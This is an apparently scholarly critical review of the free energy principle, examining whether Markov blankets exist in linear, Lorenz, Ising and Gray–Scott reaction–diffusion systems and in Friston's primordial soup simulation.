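Aguilera and colleagues asked how demanding the restriction on solenoidal flow is. They studied linear systems in which each variable returns to its average at a rate of 1, the couplings C between variables are weak, and all variables have noise of the same amplitude ς. To a first approximation, the solenoidal coupling between groups i and j is

Q_ij = (ς²/2) · (C_ij − C_jiᵀ)

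where C_ij is the influence of group j on group i. It is therefore proportional to the difference between the influences in the two directions. If an external variable influences a sensory one with a strength of 0.1, the sensory variable influences it back with a strength of 0.04, and ς is 1, the solenoidal coupling is 0.03.

In the strict version of the argument, solenoidal flow cannot couple one group of states to another, so any influence between two groups must be equal in both directions. External states can't directly influence active ones, so active states can't directly influence external ones either. Similarly, sensory states can't directly influence internal ones. This leaves a two-way chain that links external states to sensory ones, sensory to active, and active to internal. Biehl and colleagues had found the same chain and doubted whether the names "sensory" and "active" still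 made sense in it.

(The influences have to be exactly equal only when the noise is. If the noise in one variable is four times as strong, as measured by Γ, the influence on that variable must be four times as strong too.)

Aguilera and colleagues consider this a serious limitation because they think living things depend on unequal exchange with their surroundings. The two sides of a cell membrane differ, for example, and organisms regulate the matter and energy they take in and give out. In the strict version, states can circulate within a group, but interaction between groups can't keep the system out of equilibrium.

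The chain describes a pebble quite well. Heat passes between the air and the surface, between the surface and the layer beneath it, and between that layer and the core. Van Es and Kirchhoff sorted a pebble's molecules into these four groups. The strict version of the derivation therefore fits a pebble, the standard counterexample to the theory, better than it fits a bacterium.

Friston, Da Costa and Parr's form is less strict. It allows active states to influence external ones, and sensory states to influence internal ones, without any influence in return. Aguilera and colleagues say it isn't clear how this form relates to minimising free energy, and that it leads to similar problems. The form is still quite restrictive, because in a linear system of this kind, internal and external states can interact only if the sensory and active states also influence each other directly. With one variable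 in each group and equal noise, that influence must be equal in both directions. The form therefore excludes a simple loop in which the world affects the senses, the senses affect the brain, the brain affects the muscles and the muscles affect the world. Friston, Da Costa and Parr mention such loops as an interesting alternative structure.

### Average rates and rates of averages

The other main result of Aguilera and colleagues concerns a confusion between the average rate of change and the rate of change of the average. In a primary school, every pupil gets a year older each year, but the average age hardly changes because older pupils leave and younger ones arrive. The average rate of change is therefore one year per year, while the rate of change of the average is about zero.

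The free energy principle averages over all the occasions on which the blanket is in a given state. When the blanket changes, the average is over a different set of occasions. Let m be the expected external state given the blanket state b, and measure all variables from their long-run averages. For linear systems, Aguilera and colleagues derive

rate of change of the average: dm/dt = K · db/dt

average rate of change: ⟨dη/dt⟩ = J_ηη m + J_ηb b

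Here K is the matrix that turns a blanket state into the expected external state, and J contains the strengths of the direct influences, including each variable's influence on itself. The rate of change of the average follows every movement of the blanket, noise included. The average rate of change contains no noise and depends only on what acts on the external states. For weak couplings, the two expressions become

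dm/dt ≈ −½ (C_ηb + C_bηᵀ)(b − ω_b)

⟨dη/dt⟩ ≈ −½ (−C_ηb + C_bηᵀ) b

where ω_b is the noise in the blanket. The influence of the blanket on the outside, C_ηb, has opposite signs in the two lines. If the influences are equal in both directions, as the strict version requires, the average rate of change is zero while the rate of change of the average is not. The assumption that makes one step of the derivation work therefore leaves the next step with nothing to describe.

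The stone shows this without any approximation. Its surface temperature obeys

db/dt = −2.25b + η + 0.5μ + noise

When the surface is 2 degrees above its average, the air is expected to be 2 degrees above its own average and the core 1 degree. The surface therefore cools at an average rate of 4.5 − 2 − 0.5 = 2 degrees per unit of time. The expected air temperature always equals the surface temperature, so it falls at the same rate. The actual air temperature obeys dη/dt = −(η − b) + noise, so its average rate of change is −(2 − 2) = 0.

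In any system where solenoidal flow doesn't couple the groups, not just a stone, the average rate of change of the internal or external states, given the blanket, is exactly zero, by the same cancellation as in the 2013 argument. So the average flow of the internal states doesn't carry them down a slope of free energy, and at the expected state the slope is flat. The expected state moves because the blanket moves, and the average flow doesn't describe that movement.

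Aguilera and colleagues also compared the two quantities in simulations with two external, two internal, one sensory and one active variable, setting each coupling strength at random to 0.1 or −0.1. They tracked the true expected external state and an imaginary variable that obeyed the average flow. With the symmetric chain and noise of amplitude 0.1, the imaginary variable wandered at random and did not reproduce the pattern in the true one. The two still diverged under what the researchers considered the most favourable conditions, with noise reduced to 0.001 and the environment affecting the system but not the reverse.

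The simulations are less persuasive than the equations. Adding up a rate over time also adds up its errors, so even a fairly good approximation could drift. Reducing the noise doesn't help much, because in a linear system at steady state, making the noise a hundred times smaller shrinks every fluctuation by the same factor and leaves their relative sizes unchanged.

In a simpler example with one external variable and one blanket variable, the average rate of change of the external variable and that of its expected value have opposite signs. The system spirals in towards zero. When the blanket variable is at 1, the external variable has an expected value of about 0.05 and an average rate of change of about 1.15, away from zero. But the expected value itself is moving back towards zero, at an average rate of about 0.05. The example shows how misleading an average flow can be, but it isn't a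 counterexample to the strict version of the principle, because it has a solenoidal coupling between the two variables, which that version rules out.

### Inference on average

Ramstead and Sakthivadivel, who defend the principle, accept the mathematical objection. In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima* (2022), they call Aguilera and colleagues "absolutely correct" that the average of a flow differs in general from the flow of the average. They trace the confusion to one equation in a 2020 paper by Parr, Da Costa and Friston, which used the symbol for the rate of change of an expected state where it should have shown an average rate. They say the principle never needed the two to be equal.

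Correcting the symbol also removes a step that the argument relied on. Aguilera and colleagues point out that the derivation went on to use the synchronisation map to convert the motion of the expected external state into that of the expected internal state. The map connects the averages themselves, so it can convert the rate of change of an average, but converting an average rate of change requires a different map, which may not exist.

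Ramstead and Sakthivadivel also write that the principle does not specify whether systems really minimise free energy or whether we can merely describe them as doing so. This makes the principle harder to refute, but it also means it can't by itself support the claim that a system with a blanket is gathering evidence for its own existence.

In his comment *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, Sakthivadivel (2022) accepts that the criticisms of solenoidal coupling and average flow are mathematically correct but denies that they are fatal to the principle. He argues that linear systems settle on average to a fixed point, so they have no changing target to track. In his view, the principle reveals little of interest about them "because linear systems are not interesting". He conjectures that the path-based version of the principle avoids both problems.

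He may be right that the principle is more useful for nonlinear systems. Aguilera and colleagues expect nonlinearity to make the problems worse, but they don't prove it. Still, linear systems are the ones where every step can be checked exactly, and Da Costa and colleagues used them for their own simulations of active inference. If the steps fail there, defenders need to show in detail why they would hold in more complicated systems.

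Friston, Da Costa and Parr had already adopted a weaker claim in 2021, that the interpretation as Bayesian inference "emerges only in expectation—or on average". They consider this unremarkable and compare it to event-related potentials, which neuroscientists obtain by showing someone the same stimulus many times and averaging the brain's electrical responses, because a single response is too noisy to interpret.

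The comparison only partly fits, because an event-related potential follows the same set of trials through time and so shows how an average response develops. The expected internal state is an average over a new set of occasions whenever the blanket changes, like the average age in the school. Aguilera and colleagues offer a different comparison. The members of a population may, on average, act in ways that maximise the number of genes they pass on, but this is little help in predicting what a particular animal will do next, which depends on its own history.

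### What remains of the derivation

The main claims now stand as follows:

| Claim | Does it hold? |
|---|---|
| Missing influences produce a Markov blanket | Not in general; it holds with further limits on solenoidal flow |
| Internal and active states descend the surprise of the system's own states, apart from circulation among themselves | Yes, given a steady state, sparse coupling and no solenoidal flow linking them to sensory or external states |
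| The internal state at each moment encodes the posterior | Not in general |
| The expected internal state encodes the posterior | Yes, for a Gaussian steady state with a blanket and a synchronisation map |
| The expected state moves as the average flow indicates | Not in general |

Da Costa and colleagues proved the claim about the expected internal state. Their theorem needs neither sparse coupling nor any limit on solenoidal flow, so Aguilera and colleagues' results do not affect it. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?* (2026) reflects this position, saying that the inferential reading requires both a blanket and a synchronisation condition.

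Some papers are less careful. *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (2025) derives an equation for the most likely internal states, then concludes that the internal and active states themselves minimise free energy. *Self-orthogonalizing attractor neural networks emerging from the free energy principle* says that internal states infer external states, without adding "on average".

The theorem is sound but fairly modest. Da Costa and colleagues define the beliefs so that the divergence is zero at the expected internal state. In a Gaussian distribution, that state is also the most probable, so surprise is lowest there, and therefore free energy is too. Only the existence of the synchronisation map could have turned out otherwise. If the map exists, blanket states that go with different average external states also go with different average internal states. This is a fact about correlations,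 and the theorem doesn't establish how they arose or whether the system uses them.

The theorem also doesn't show that an individual system gets better at inference over time. In one of Da Costa and colleagues' simulations, a system started close to exact inference, but solenoidal flow carried it into states where its inference was inaccurate. The same flow helped it return sooner to its steady state, where its predictions became accurate again. In a system without noise, the free energy can rise and fall forever, though Da Costa and colleagues remark that such systems aren't representative of living ones.

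We can learn more from the theorem about an individual system when its internal state stays close to the expected one. If the variance of the stone's core temperature, given the surface temperature, were 0.01 instead of 1, the average divergence from the posterior would be 0.02 nats instead of 2, and a single reading of the core would be a good guide to what can be inferred about the air from the surface. A defender can therefore say that the theorem applies to individual systems when this variance is small.

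For that to happen, the core must have little noise of its own and must follow the surface quickly. A core that responds slowly still reflects earlier surface temperatures, and in the theorem any such trace of the past counts as scatter around the expected state. This is a serious limitation for a theory of belief, because memory is a trace of the past. When a squirrel remembers where it buried a nut, its brain carries information about the nut's present position that its senses and muscles may lack at that moment. But if its senses and muscles formed a Markov blanket in the steady state, its brain could add nothing to what they already indicate about the outside world. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the squirrel's memory, which is a much clearer case of a belief about the outside world than the temperature of a stone. The path version allows for such memories because it uses the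 blanket's whole history, but the map to beliefs that it needs for strange particles is still only a conjecture.

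## How common are Markov blankets in physical systems?

The theorem about expected internal states applies only to systems with a Markov blanket, and critics of the principle disagree about how many systems have one. Those who call the principle overbroad assume that nearly everything does, including stones. Others argue, on more technical grounds, that hardly anything has an exact one. Both claims can't be true under the same definition. If the principle requires exact blankets and these are rare, it doesn't make stones agents, but it may not apply to bacteria either. If an approximate blanket is enough, bacteria probably qualify, but so may many other things, depending on how much approximation is allowed.

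### How much gets past the blanket

Aguilera and colleagues calculated how far a weakly coupled linear system falls short of an exact blanket. As before, each variable returns to its average at a rate of 1, C_ij is the influence of group j on group i, and all the noise has the same amplitude ς. Internal and external states have no direct influence on each other. A blanket then requires the entries that link them in the inverse covariance matrix H to be zero. Ignoring products of three or more couplings, they found

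H_ημ ≈ −(1/4ς²) · (C_ηs C_μsᵀ + C_ηa C_μaᵀ)

Each product multiplies a blanket state's influence on the outside by its influence on the inside, and so reflects the related traces that its past fluctuations leave on both sides. For an external state and a neighbouring sensory state, the corresponding entry is

H_ηs ≈ −(1/2ς²) · (C_ηs + C_sηᵀ)

Suppose each group has one variable, every permitted coupling is 0.1, and ς is 1. The entry for two neighbours that influence each other is about −0.1. The entry for the internal and external variables is −¼ × (0.01 + 0.01) = −0.005, a twentieth of the size.

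An entry of −0.005 means that inside and outside have a correlation of about 0.005 once we know the blanket. An experimenter would need roughly 300,000 independent observations to detect this reliably. The mutual information between inside and outside given the blanket is about 0.0000125 nats. The theory uses the posterior over external states given the blanket alone, whereas the best posterior would also take account of the internal states. The average divergence between these two posteriors equals this mutual information, so treating the blanket as exact introduces almost no error in this example.

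The error grows faster than the couplings do. Doubling every coupling to 0.2 doubles the entry for neighbours to −0.2 but quadruples the entry for inside and outside to −0.02. For strong couplings the formula no longer applies, and the dependence between inside and outside can be substantial, as in Biehl and colleagues' example, where a correlation of 0.15 remains. Contributions from different blanket variables also add up. Ten sensory variables that each influence the same internal and external variables with a strength of 0.1 contribute −0.025 in total, although influences with mixed signs would partly cancel.

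Aguilera and colleagues conclude that relatively few systems with the standard pattern of influences have an exact blanket. One exception is a system with equal noise in which every influence is equally strong in both directions. Its inverse covariance matrix is proportional to its matrix of influences, so a missing influence always produces a zero. The three-temperature stone is one example. Two other arrangements make both products in the formula vanish. In one, the blanket has two layers, with the outside connected only to the sensory states and the inside only to the active ones. In the other, influence runs one way round a loop. Strong couplings generally spoil these blankets too, because longer products of couplings then matter.

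The one-way loop also has an exact blanket when each of its four variables drives the next with the same strength. The entries for opposite variables are then zero at any strength for which the loop has a steady state. The loop circulates constantly, so an exact blanket doesn't require equilibrium. But this blanket depends on the four strengths being exactly equal, and nothing in an animal's interactions with its environment would keep them equal.

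### Does size help?

Whether exact blankets are "rare" depends on which systems one counts. Heins and Da Costa make this point in their reply, and argue that real systems may be far from a random selection. For a Gaussian steady state with constant solenoidal flow, they show that an external variable η, on which an internal variable μ has no direct influence, is independent of μ given everything else exactly when

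Σᵢ Q_ηi H_iμ = 0

The sum runs over every variable i except η. Q_ηi is the solenoidal coupling between η and i, and H_iμ is the entry for direct statistical dependence between i and μ. A variable contributes only if it has both links. In a large system where each variable is linked to only a few others, most terms are zero.

Suppose each variable has five links of each kind, placed at random. With 20 candidate variables, the five linked to η and the five linked to μ have none in common about 19 per cent of the time. With 1,000 candidates, the figure rises to about 97.5 per cent. Heins and Da Costa expect blankets to become likely in this way as the number of variables grows.

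This shows that most pairs of internal and external variables would be independent given the rest, but an exact blanket requires this of every pair. A system with 500 external and 400 internal variables has 200,000 pairs, so if 2.5 per cent fail the condition, about 5,000 pairs are still dependent. Links in physical systems also aren't random. If interactions are local, a variable just outside the boundary and one just inside it are likely to share neighbours, however large the rest of the system is. Adding more distant surroundings adds pairs that are easy to separate, but doesn't make the pairs at the boundary any easier to separate.

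Heins and Da Costa say that their argument depends on whether solenoidal and statistical links in real systems are local, and that researchers still have to check this in realistic models. When solenoidal flow varies from state to state, the argument also needs a further kind of locality, in which the coupling between two variables depends only on those two variables. They think this is natural for neighbouring cells or for animals in a group.

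### Two coupled Lorenz systems

Friston, Heins and colleagues (2021) proposed a bolder idea, the "sparse coupling conjecture", in *Stochastic Chaos and Markov Blankets*. They conjecture that in sufficiently large and nonlinear systems, two variables are conditionally independent, given all the others, whenever at least one of them has no influence on the other. If an influence is missing, a certain sum of terms must be zero in every state of the system. Either every term is zero, which makes the two variables conditionally independent, or the terms cancel exactly in every state. Friston and colleagues argue that such cancellations become vanishingly rare as systems grow, but accept that they are the norm in linear systems.

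They admit that the conjecture is surprising. Sunshine warms a pavement and the pavement has no effect on the sun, yet the conjecture implies that, in a complex enough model, the two are independent given everything else. Their intuition is that we can't learn where a thing is from how it is moving. But a pavement's temperature builds up from past warming, so it can still carry information about the sunshine.

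One demonstration of a blanket in a nonlinear system uses the Lorenz system, three equations that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz derived from a model of convection. It is a standard example of chaos, in which tiny differences at the start soon lead to very different paths. The demonstration joins two Lorenz systems by letting the first variable of each influence the first variable of the other. These two variables make up the proposed blanket. The other two variables of one system are external, and those of the other system are internal.

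Friston and colleagues then fitted a simpler set of equations with a Gaussian steady state to the motion of the coupled systems. In the fitted equations, the required entries of H are zero. The second variables of the two systems are strongly correlated but become independent once the blanket is known, as the theory requires. Friston and colleagues make "no claim" that the original Lorenz systems have a blanket, with or without coupling.

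A Gaussian approximation can treat variables as independent when they are dependent in the original system. The Lorenz equations stay the same when the signs of the first two variables are reversed, so in the long run the third variable has no linear correlation with either. But it does depend on them, because its rate of change contains their product. Similarly, a number chosen at random from −1, 0 and 1 has no correlation with its own square, although it determines the square. For Gaussian variables, zero correlation means independence, so a Gaussian model can't represent dependence without correlation.

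Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues (2022), in *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium*, tested the Lorenz equations themselves. Heins was a co-author of this paper as well. They ran ten million simulations from random starting points and divided the range of each of the six variables into 25 bins. The mutual information between inside and outside, given the blanket, was clearly above zero, so the blanket was absent. Ten million samples are few for a grid of about 244 million cells, and sampling error alone could suggest some dependence. But two uncoupled Lorenz systems, analysed in the same way, showed almost none. (The two papers print the coupling constant with opposite signs, so this may not be exactly the system that Friston and colleagues approximated.)

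Their other test avoided sampling error by using an Ising model with only six units, few enough to compute every probability exactly. Each unit is either +1 or −1 and tends to align with or oppose the units that influence it. The inside and outside had no direct influence on each other. When all influences were equal in both directions, the system settled into equilibrium and had an exact blanket. Its energy is then the sum of two parts, one involving the inside and the blanket, the other the blanket and the outside. Probabilities depend on the exponential of the energy, so they split into two factors, as conditional independence requires.

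Aguilera and colleagues then drew 10,000 sets of unequal influences for each of several settings. The further a system was from equilibrium, as measured by how differently it would behave if time ran backwards, the more its inside and outside depended on each other given the blanket. The effect was strongest near the point where the units switch from disorder to collective order. This is only a tendency, since the uniform four-variable loop is out of equilibrium and has an exact blanket. The tendency is still awkward for a theory of life, because living things are out of equilibrium. They acknowledge that both of their systems have only six variables, and that larger ones might behave differently.

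### Weak blankets

In *Weak Markov Blankets in High-Dimensional, Sparsely-Coupled Random Dynamical Systems*, Sakthivadivel (2022) argues that we shouldn't expect a living thing to have an exact blanket, because it is always exchanging material with its surroundings. He therefore defines a "blanket index" that measures how far a system is from having one. For a pair of one internal and one external variable, the index is the sum in Heins and Da Costa's condition. For the whole system, it is the total of those sums over all such pairs. The blanket is exact if the index is zero for every pair, and "weak" if the index is small.

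He calls an index small by comparison with the largest value it could have. If no term in the sum can exceed h in size, the index for one pair in a system of n variables can be at most h(n − 1). Let X be the actual index divided by this maximum. If the terms are independent of one another and average zero, then

P(|X| > ε) < 2 exp(−½(n − 1)ε²)

for any threshold ε. With ε at 0.1, the bound is about 0.014 for 1,000 variables and about 4 × 10⁻²² for 10,000. For all pairs together, one multiplies it by the number of pairs. If 4,500 of the 10,000 variables are internal and 4,500 external, the result is still below 10⁻¹⁴, so it is practically certain that every pair is below the threshold. The bound remains useful if the terms depend on one another only slightly, and he extends the argument to some cases where the flow operator is nonlinear.

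But dividing by the maximum makes the result much weaker than it sounds. Suppose each term is h or −h with equal probability, which satisfies the assumptions. The typical size of the sum is then h times the square root of the number of terms:

| Number of variables | Typical index | Largest possible index | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 10h | 100h | 0.1 |
| 10,001 | 100h | 10,000h | 0.01 |
| 1,000,001 | 1,000h | 1,000,000h | 0.001 |

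As the system grows, the ratio falls but the index rises. The entry of H that must be zero for a blanket to exist equals the index divided by the strength of the noise, so it rises too. To know how strongly inside and outside still depend on each other, we would have to compare that entry with the diagonal entries of H, which the theorem doesn't do. Sakthivadivel acknowledges that he has proved only relative "blanketed-ness" and that his assumptions describe "a more particular class of complex systems", not physical systems in general.

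One of those assumptions, that solenoidal couplings average zero, rests on an argument about timescales. A cell constantly replaces its molecules, but properties such as its shape change much more slowly. On the slower timescale, the fast exchanges average out and many couplings effectively disappear. He concludes that "we only need blankets on the ones we wish to measure", meaning the slow variables that make the system what it is. This is sensible physics, but it means that whether a system has a blanket depends partly on what someone wants to measure.

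He also sketches an argument that any two distinguishable systems must have a blanket between them, since without one they would mix and become statistically identical. This doesn't follow, because two variables with averages of 0 and 100 and a correlation of 0.5 are easy to tell apart even if no third variable makes them conditionally independent.

Other defenders have drawn stronger conclusions from the theorem. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022), which Sakthivadivel co-wrote, says that essentially all physical systems have Markov blankets and that the blankets are rare only in small, low-dimensional systems. It describes Aguilera and colleagues' examples as damped springs with one degree of freedom each. But Aguilera and colleagues' formula applies to groups of any size, and nothing in it makes the dependence vanish as the groups grow.

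Ramstead (2022), in *One person's modus ponens*, used the theorem against Raja and colleagues, who had argued that the principle can't cover some interesting systems because they have no blanket. He replied that, as the number of variables grows, essentially all systems have one "in the appropriate sense". He suggested that weak blankets may even help with the shifting boundary of a candle flame, Friston's example of something without a blanket. He makes the principle less narrow by conceding the first premise of the overbreadth charge. If weak blankets are enough, stones almost certainly have them, and flames may too.

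### A test on self-replicating spots

Most of this debate concerns abstract equations, with no structure that anyone would mistake for an organism. In October 2026, the physicist John Pearson published a test on something more lifelike, *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?* The Gray–Scott model describes two chemicals that spread through a thin layer and react. One, U, is supplied from outside. The other, V, turns U into more V and gradually decays. With u and v as their concentrations, the equations are

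∂u/∂t = D_u ∇²u − uv² + F(1 − u)
∂v/∂t = D_v ∇²v + uv² − (F + k)v

The terms with ∇² describe diffusion, uv² is the reaction, F is the rate of supply, and F + k is the rate at which V disappears. In 1993 Pearson showed that spots of V can form in this model, grow and divide. When crowded, they also compete for U and die.

For the new study he simulated a square of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and used software to outline the spots. One long run gave him 500 snapshots and 96,315 observations, each of one spot in one snapshot. He summarised the inside of a spot by the average concentration of V in its core, and the outside by the average in a ring 24 pixels wide around it. He then asked how much the two averages depended on each other, given some information about the boundary.

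His main candidate for the blanket was the flux, the net amounts of U and V diffusing across the boundary. In a linear analysis, taking account of flux reduced the correlation between inside and outside from −0.24 to −0.19, which removed about 38 per cent of their shared variance. An exact blanket would have removed all of it. A more general analysis, which can also detect nonlinear relationships, gave a different picture:

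| What is known | Mutual information between inside and outside (nats) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.075 |
| Flux across the boundary | 0.130 |
| Concentrations at the boundary | 0.061 |

For Gaussian variables, these values would correspond to correlations of about 0.37, 0.48 and 0.34. Conditioning on the flux increased the dependence by 73 per cent, and the dependence rose in all 20 random subsamples that Pearson tested. Conditioning on the concentrations at the boundary reduced it by only 19 per cent, whereas a Markov blanket would eliminate it.

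Conditioning on the flux makes the inside and the outside more dependent on each other, because the flux is a common effect of both, like the wet pavement that rain and the sprinkler can both cause. Diffusion depends on the difference between concentrations. If the flux were the inside concentration minus the outside one, anyone who knew that the flux was 2 and the inside was 5 could work out that the outside was 3. The flux across a boundary can therefore be a poor choice of blanket, even though accounts of the free energy principle often describe the blanket as the place where a system and its environment interact.

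Pearson tested several less interesting explanations, including crowding, the stage of a spot's life, and differences in size and shape, but none accounted for the dependence. A different way of outlining the spots gave a similar result, with mutual information rising from 0.086 to 0.148 nats after conditioning on flux. The dependence was about four times stronger in the older two-thirds of the spots than in the youngest third, so it seems to build up during a spot's life.

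He then tried a thicker blanket. He added information about a band of the surrounding layer and measured the dependence between the spot's core and the region beyond the band. This avoided a problem with an earlier attempt, in which mutual information had dropped almost to zero only because the supposed blanket overlapped the region it was meant to separate from the spot. As a control, he did the same for disks of similar size placed where there was no spot:

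| Width of the band (pixels) | Disks without spots (nats) | Spots (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| No band, flux only | 0.217 | 0.173 |
| 8 | 0.018 | 0.092 |
| 16 | −0.008 | 0.032 |
| 24 | −0.006 | 0.000 |
| 40 | −0.006 | 0.004 |

True mutual information can't be negative, so the negative figures are estimation error. The top row's figures differ from the earlier 0.130 because the outside region was different. A band about as thick as a spot's radius (about 21 pixels) separates the spot almost completely from what lies beyond it, but a disk of ordinary background needs a band only 16 pixels thick.

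Diffusion creates this kind of blanket by carrying influence from one place to the next, so a thick enough layer will separate almost any region from its distant surroundings. The blanket also doesn't belong to a single spot as a membrane belongs to a cell. With about 193 spots per snapshot, the gap between neighbours is roughly 30 to 40 pixels, so 24-pixel bands around adjacent spots would often overlap.

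### Free energy without inference

Pearson also computed a variational free energy for the spots, even though their boundaries had failed as blankets. He treated the outside concentration as the hidden cause and the flux as the observation. For the belief q, he used a Gaussian whose mean was the outside concentration predicted from the spot's core. The median divergence of q from the posterior was only 0.010 nats, so the free energy was almost equal to the surprise of the flux.

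Averaged over 689 divisions, free energy rose as a spot approached division, fell when it divided, and began rising again in the daughter spots. But a much simpler measure, how far a spot's profile departed from the average profile, followed nearly the same curve. The two averaged curves had a correlation of 0.93, partly because both measures track the size of the spot.

The chemical equations contain no term for the core's average, the ring's average or the flux, and Pearson could have computed the same free energy whether or not a spot inferred anything. He argues that a good fit is evidence of inference only if the fit could have failed without inference. A flexible statistical model will fit almost any smooth, roughly Gaussian system. His result supports the earlier conclusion about the steam governor, that being able to describe a system this way is poor evidence that it is an agent.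 Here, though, the description comes from measured statistics rather than constants chosen to make it work.

### How far the spot experiment reaches

The inside and outside were each summarised by a single average. This can't explain the failure of the flux, because averaging can hide dependence but can't create it, provided the choice of regions doesn't itself depend on the concentrations. Pearson calls that a reasonable assumption but hasn't verified it. The success of the thick band is less secure, since a fuller description of the inside and outside might reveal dependence that the averages hide. The boundary was also summarised by only two numbers at a time, and a complete record of the concentrations all the way round might separate inside from outside better.

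The simulation was deterministic, whereas the free energy principle usually assumes random fluctuations. The results also come from one setting of one model. Pearson can't prove that his long run samples the model's true steady state, although separate runs gave similar correlations. He defined the spots using the same concentrations that he then tested for independence, which could introduce some dependence. He also outlined the spots with an alternative method, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

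He also tested the boundary at a single instant, while the path version of the theory uses its whole history. The boundary would probably be a much better blanket under that version. In a reaction–diffusion system, a region's starting state and the concentrations around its edge over time determine everything that happens inside. Apart from any dependence between starting states, the history of the edge would therefore be an excellent blanket, whether or not the region contains a spot.

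### What strict and loose standards imply for the charge

On a strict standard, the first premise of the overbreadth charge is false, because most things don't have exact Markov blankets. The principle therefore doesn't make them agents. But this doesn't help its defenders much, because the systems most likely to have exact blankets are those near equilibrium, with equal influences in both directions. An idealised stone has one, while an organism with separate routes for sensation and action generally doesn't. Real stones warm up in the sun and cool at night, so they may not have exact blankets either. In that case, the definition excludes both stones and bacteria, so it can't explain the difference between them.

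A defender can reasonably answer that physics relies on approximations everywhere and that no one should demand an exact zero. In the weakly coupled example, the error of 0.0000125 nats is too small to matter. But a looser standard makes the charge more serious than the critics who made it supposed. They worried about stones and pendulums, which are at least distinct objects. Pearson's control disks have good approximate blankets even though they are just patches of background. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* also points out that the number of possible blankets grows combinatorially with the number of components. With only 20 variables, there are about 3.5 billion ways to label them as internal, external or blanket.

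The results for the spots do not suggest that a standard between these extremes would admit organisms and exclude everything else. With a band 16 pixels wide and a limit of 0.01 nats, the disks would pass and the spots would fail, while a wider band would let both through. In this system, a self-replicating spot is harder to separate from its surroundings than the background is, because its influence extends further. A defender who accepts approximate blankets can still say that agency requires more than a blanket, such as a synchronisation map or a model of the future. The defender must then use those further conditions to answer the overbreadth charge, since nearly everything has an approximate blanket.

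## How far does the boundary depend on the modeller's choices?

If an approximate blanket is enough, most systems have many, and a researcher who wants to talk about *the* boundary of a system has to pick one. Papers on the free energy principle often take the boundary as given. A few set out a procedure for finding it, which lets us see how much of the answer comes from the system and how much from the modeller. The best known is the one Friston used in his 2013 simulation of a "primordial soup".

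### Finding a cell in the soup

The soup's 128 particles, which Friston calls subsystems, move on a flat surface. Each has a position, a velocity and three electrochemical states that follow the chaotic Lorenz equations. Two subsystems affect each other's movement and electrochemical states only when they are less than 1 unit apart. Friction slows the subsystems, and another force draws them all towards the centre. Friston chose a third of them at random and made them "functionally closed", which means they still push and pull their neighbours but can't alter the neighbours' electrochemical states.

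He reports that most parameter settings lead to a restless cluster that settles into a regular pattern of behaviour after about 1,000 seconds. Other settings produce a gas, something like a crystal, or violent collisions that never die down. He let one soup run for 2,048 seconds and then looked for a Markov blanket as follows:

1. Build a matrix A of influences. An entry is 1 if one subsystem influenced another at any time in the last 256 seconds, and 0 otherwise.
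2. Compute B = A + Aᵀ + AᵀA. The three terms pick out a subsystem's children, its parents and the other parents of its children, which together make up its blanket in Pearl's sense.
3. Find the principal eigenvector of B. This gives every subsystem a score, which is high for those with many links to other well-connected subsystems. Declare the eight with the highest scores internal.
4. Use B to read off the blanket of those eight. Call a member of the blanket sensory if any external subsystem influences it, and active if none does.

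The internal subsystems formed a small loop with a projection that Friston compares to a cilium, one of the tiny hairs on many cells. The active subsystems lay around the loop, with the sensory ones further out, an arrangement that reminded him of a cytoskeleton supporting a membrane.

He then tested whether the interior carried information about the outside. He summarised the internal electrochemical activity over the last 512 seconds as 32 patterns and, for each of the 82 external subsystems, looked for the combination of patterns that best matched its movement. As a control, he repeated the analysis with the external movements reversed in time. Five subsystems scored higher than the best score in the control, and he put the probability of this happening by chance at 0.00052.

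That figure is too low because it relies on treating the best score from a single control as an exact threshold. If inside and outside were unrelated, the two sets of 82 scores would be interchangeable, and the five highest of all 164 would all come from the true analysis about 3 per cent of the time. Even this assumes that the scores are independent, which is doubtful for subsystems that interact. The 32 patterns also drew on internal activity from before each moment and up to 16 seconds after it, so the match isn't a forecast. Friston leaves open whether the interior was predicting the movements or causing them.

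More importantly, the test can't confirm that the proposed boundary is a Markov blanket. It checks for dependence between inside and outside, but a Markov blanket requires that dependence to vanish once we know the blanket's state. Friston inferred the blanket from the pattern of influences, and he later agreed that this pattern doesn't guarantee a Markov blanket.

The lesion tests described earlier, in which Friston silenced the electrochemical influence of one group at a time, have a similar limitation. When he silenced the active subsystems, they left the interior and let sensory ones in. Sensory subsystems drifted outwards when silenced, and internal ones moved out through their own blanket. But he reports no lesion to a group chosen by some other rule, so we can't tell whether these groups were special or whether silencing any eight neighbours would have done similar damage.

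### Choices made by hand

In his doctoral thesis, *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, Biehl (2018) points out that the number eight is arbitrary. Because the procedure always takes the top eight, it finds exactly one entity whether the soup contains one, several or none.

A much simpler system shows how much this number matters. Take a row of nine identical elements, numbered 1 to 9, in which neighbours influence each other equally. The eigenvector scores are highest in the middle and fall towards the ends. Friston's procedure then gives:

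| Number declared internal | Internal | Active | Sensory | External |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4, 6 | 3, 7 | 1, 2, 8, 9 |
| 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 3, 7 | 2, 8 | 1, 9 |
| 5 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 1, 2, 8, 9 | none | none |

Element 3 is sensory, active or internal depending on a number that the modeller picks in advance. The example also suggests that the soup's "cytoskeleton" could be a product of the labelling rule. When neighbours influence each other, the rule in step 4 labels the blanket elements that touch the outside as sensory and those behind them as active, so the same two layers appear in a row of nine identical elements.

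Bruineberg and colleagues ask why the matrix records only electrochemical influences, when the subsystems also push and pull each other. According to Friston's paper, both kinds of influence share the same matrix because both depend on distance. This holds for ordinary subsystems but not for functionally closed ones. Two ordinary subsystems within range always influence each other electrochemically, so if an active subsystem influences an external one that doesn't influence it back, the external one must be closed. But a closed subsystem still exerts a force on its neighbours. Once we count forces, every active subsystem that acts directly on the outside becomes sensory. Many of these also interact with the interior, which sensory states are not supposed to do, so the division into four groups fails.

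The modeller also chooses the time window. Two subsystems that came within range for an instant count as linked, just like two that spent all 256 seconds side by side, so a longer window can only add links. Bruineberg and colleagues also note that Friston assumed the soup had reached its steady state by the time he stopped the simulation.

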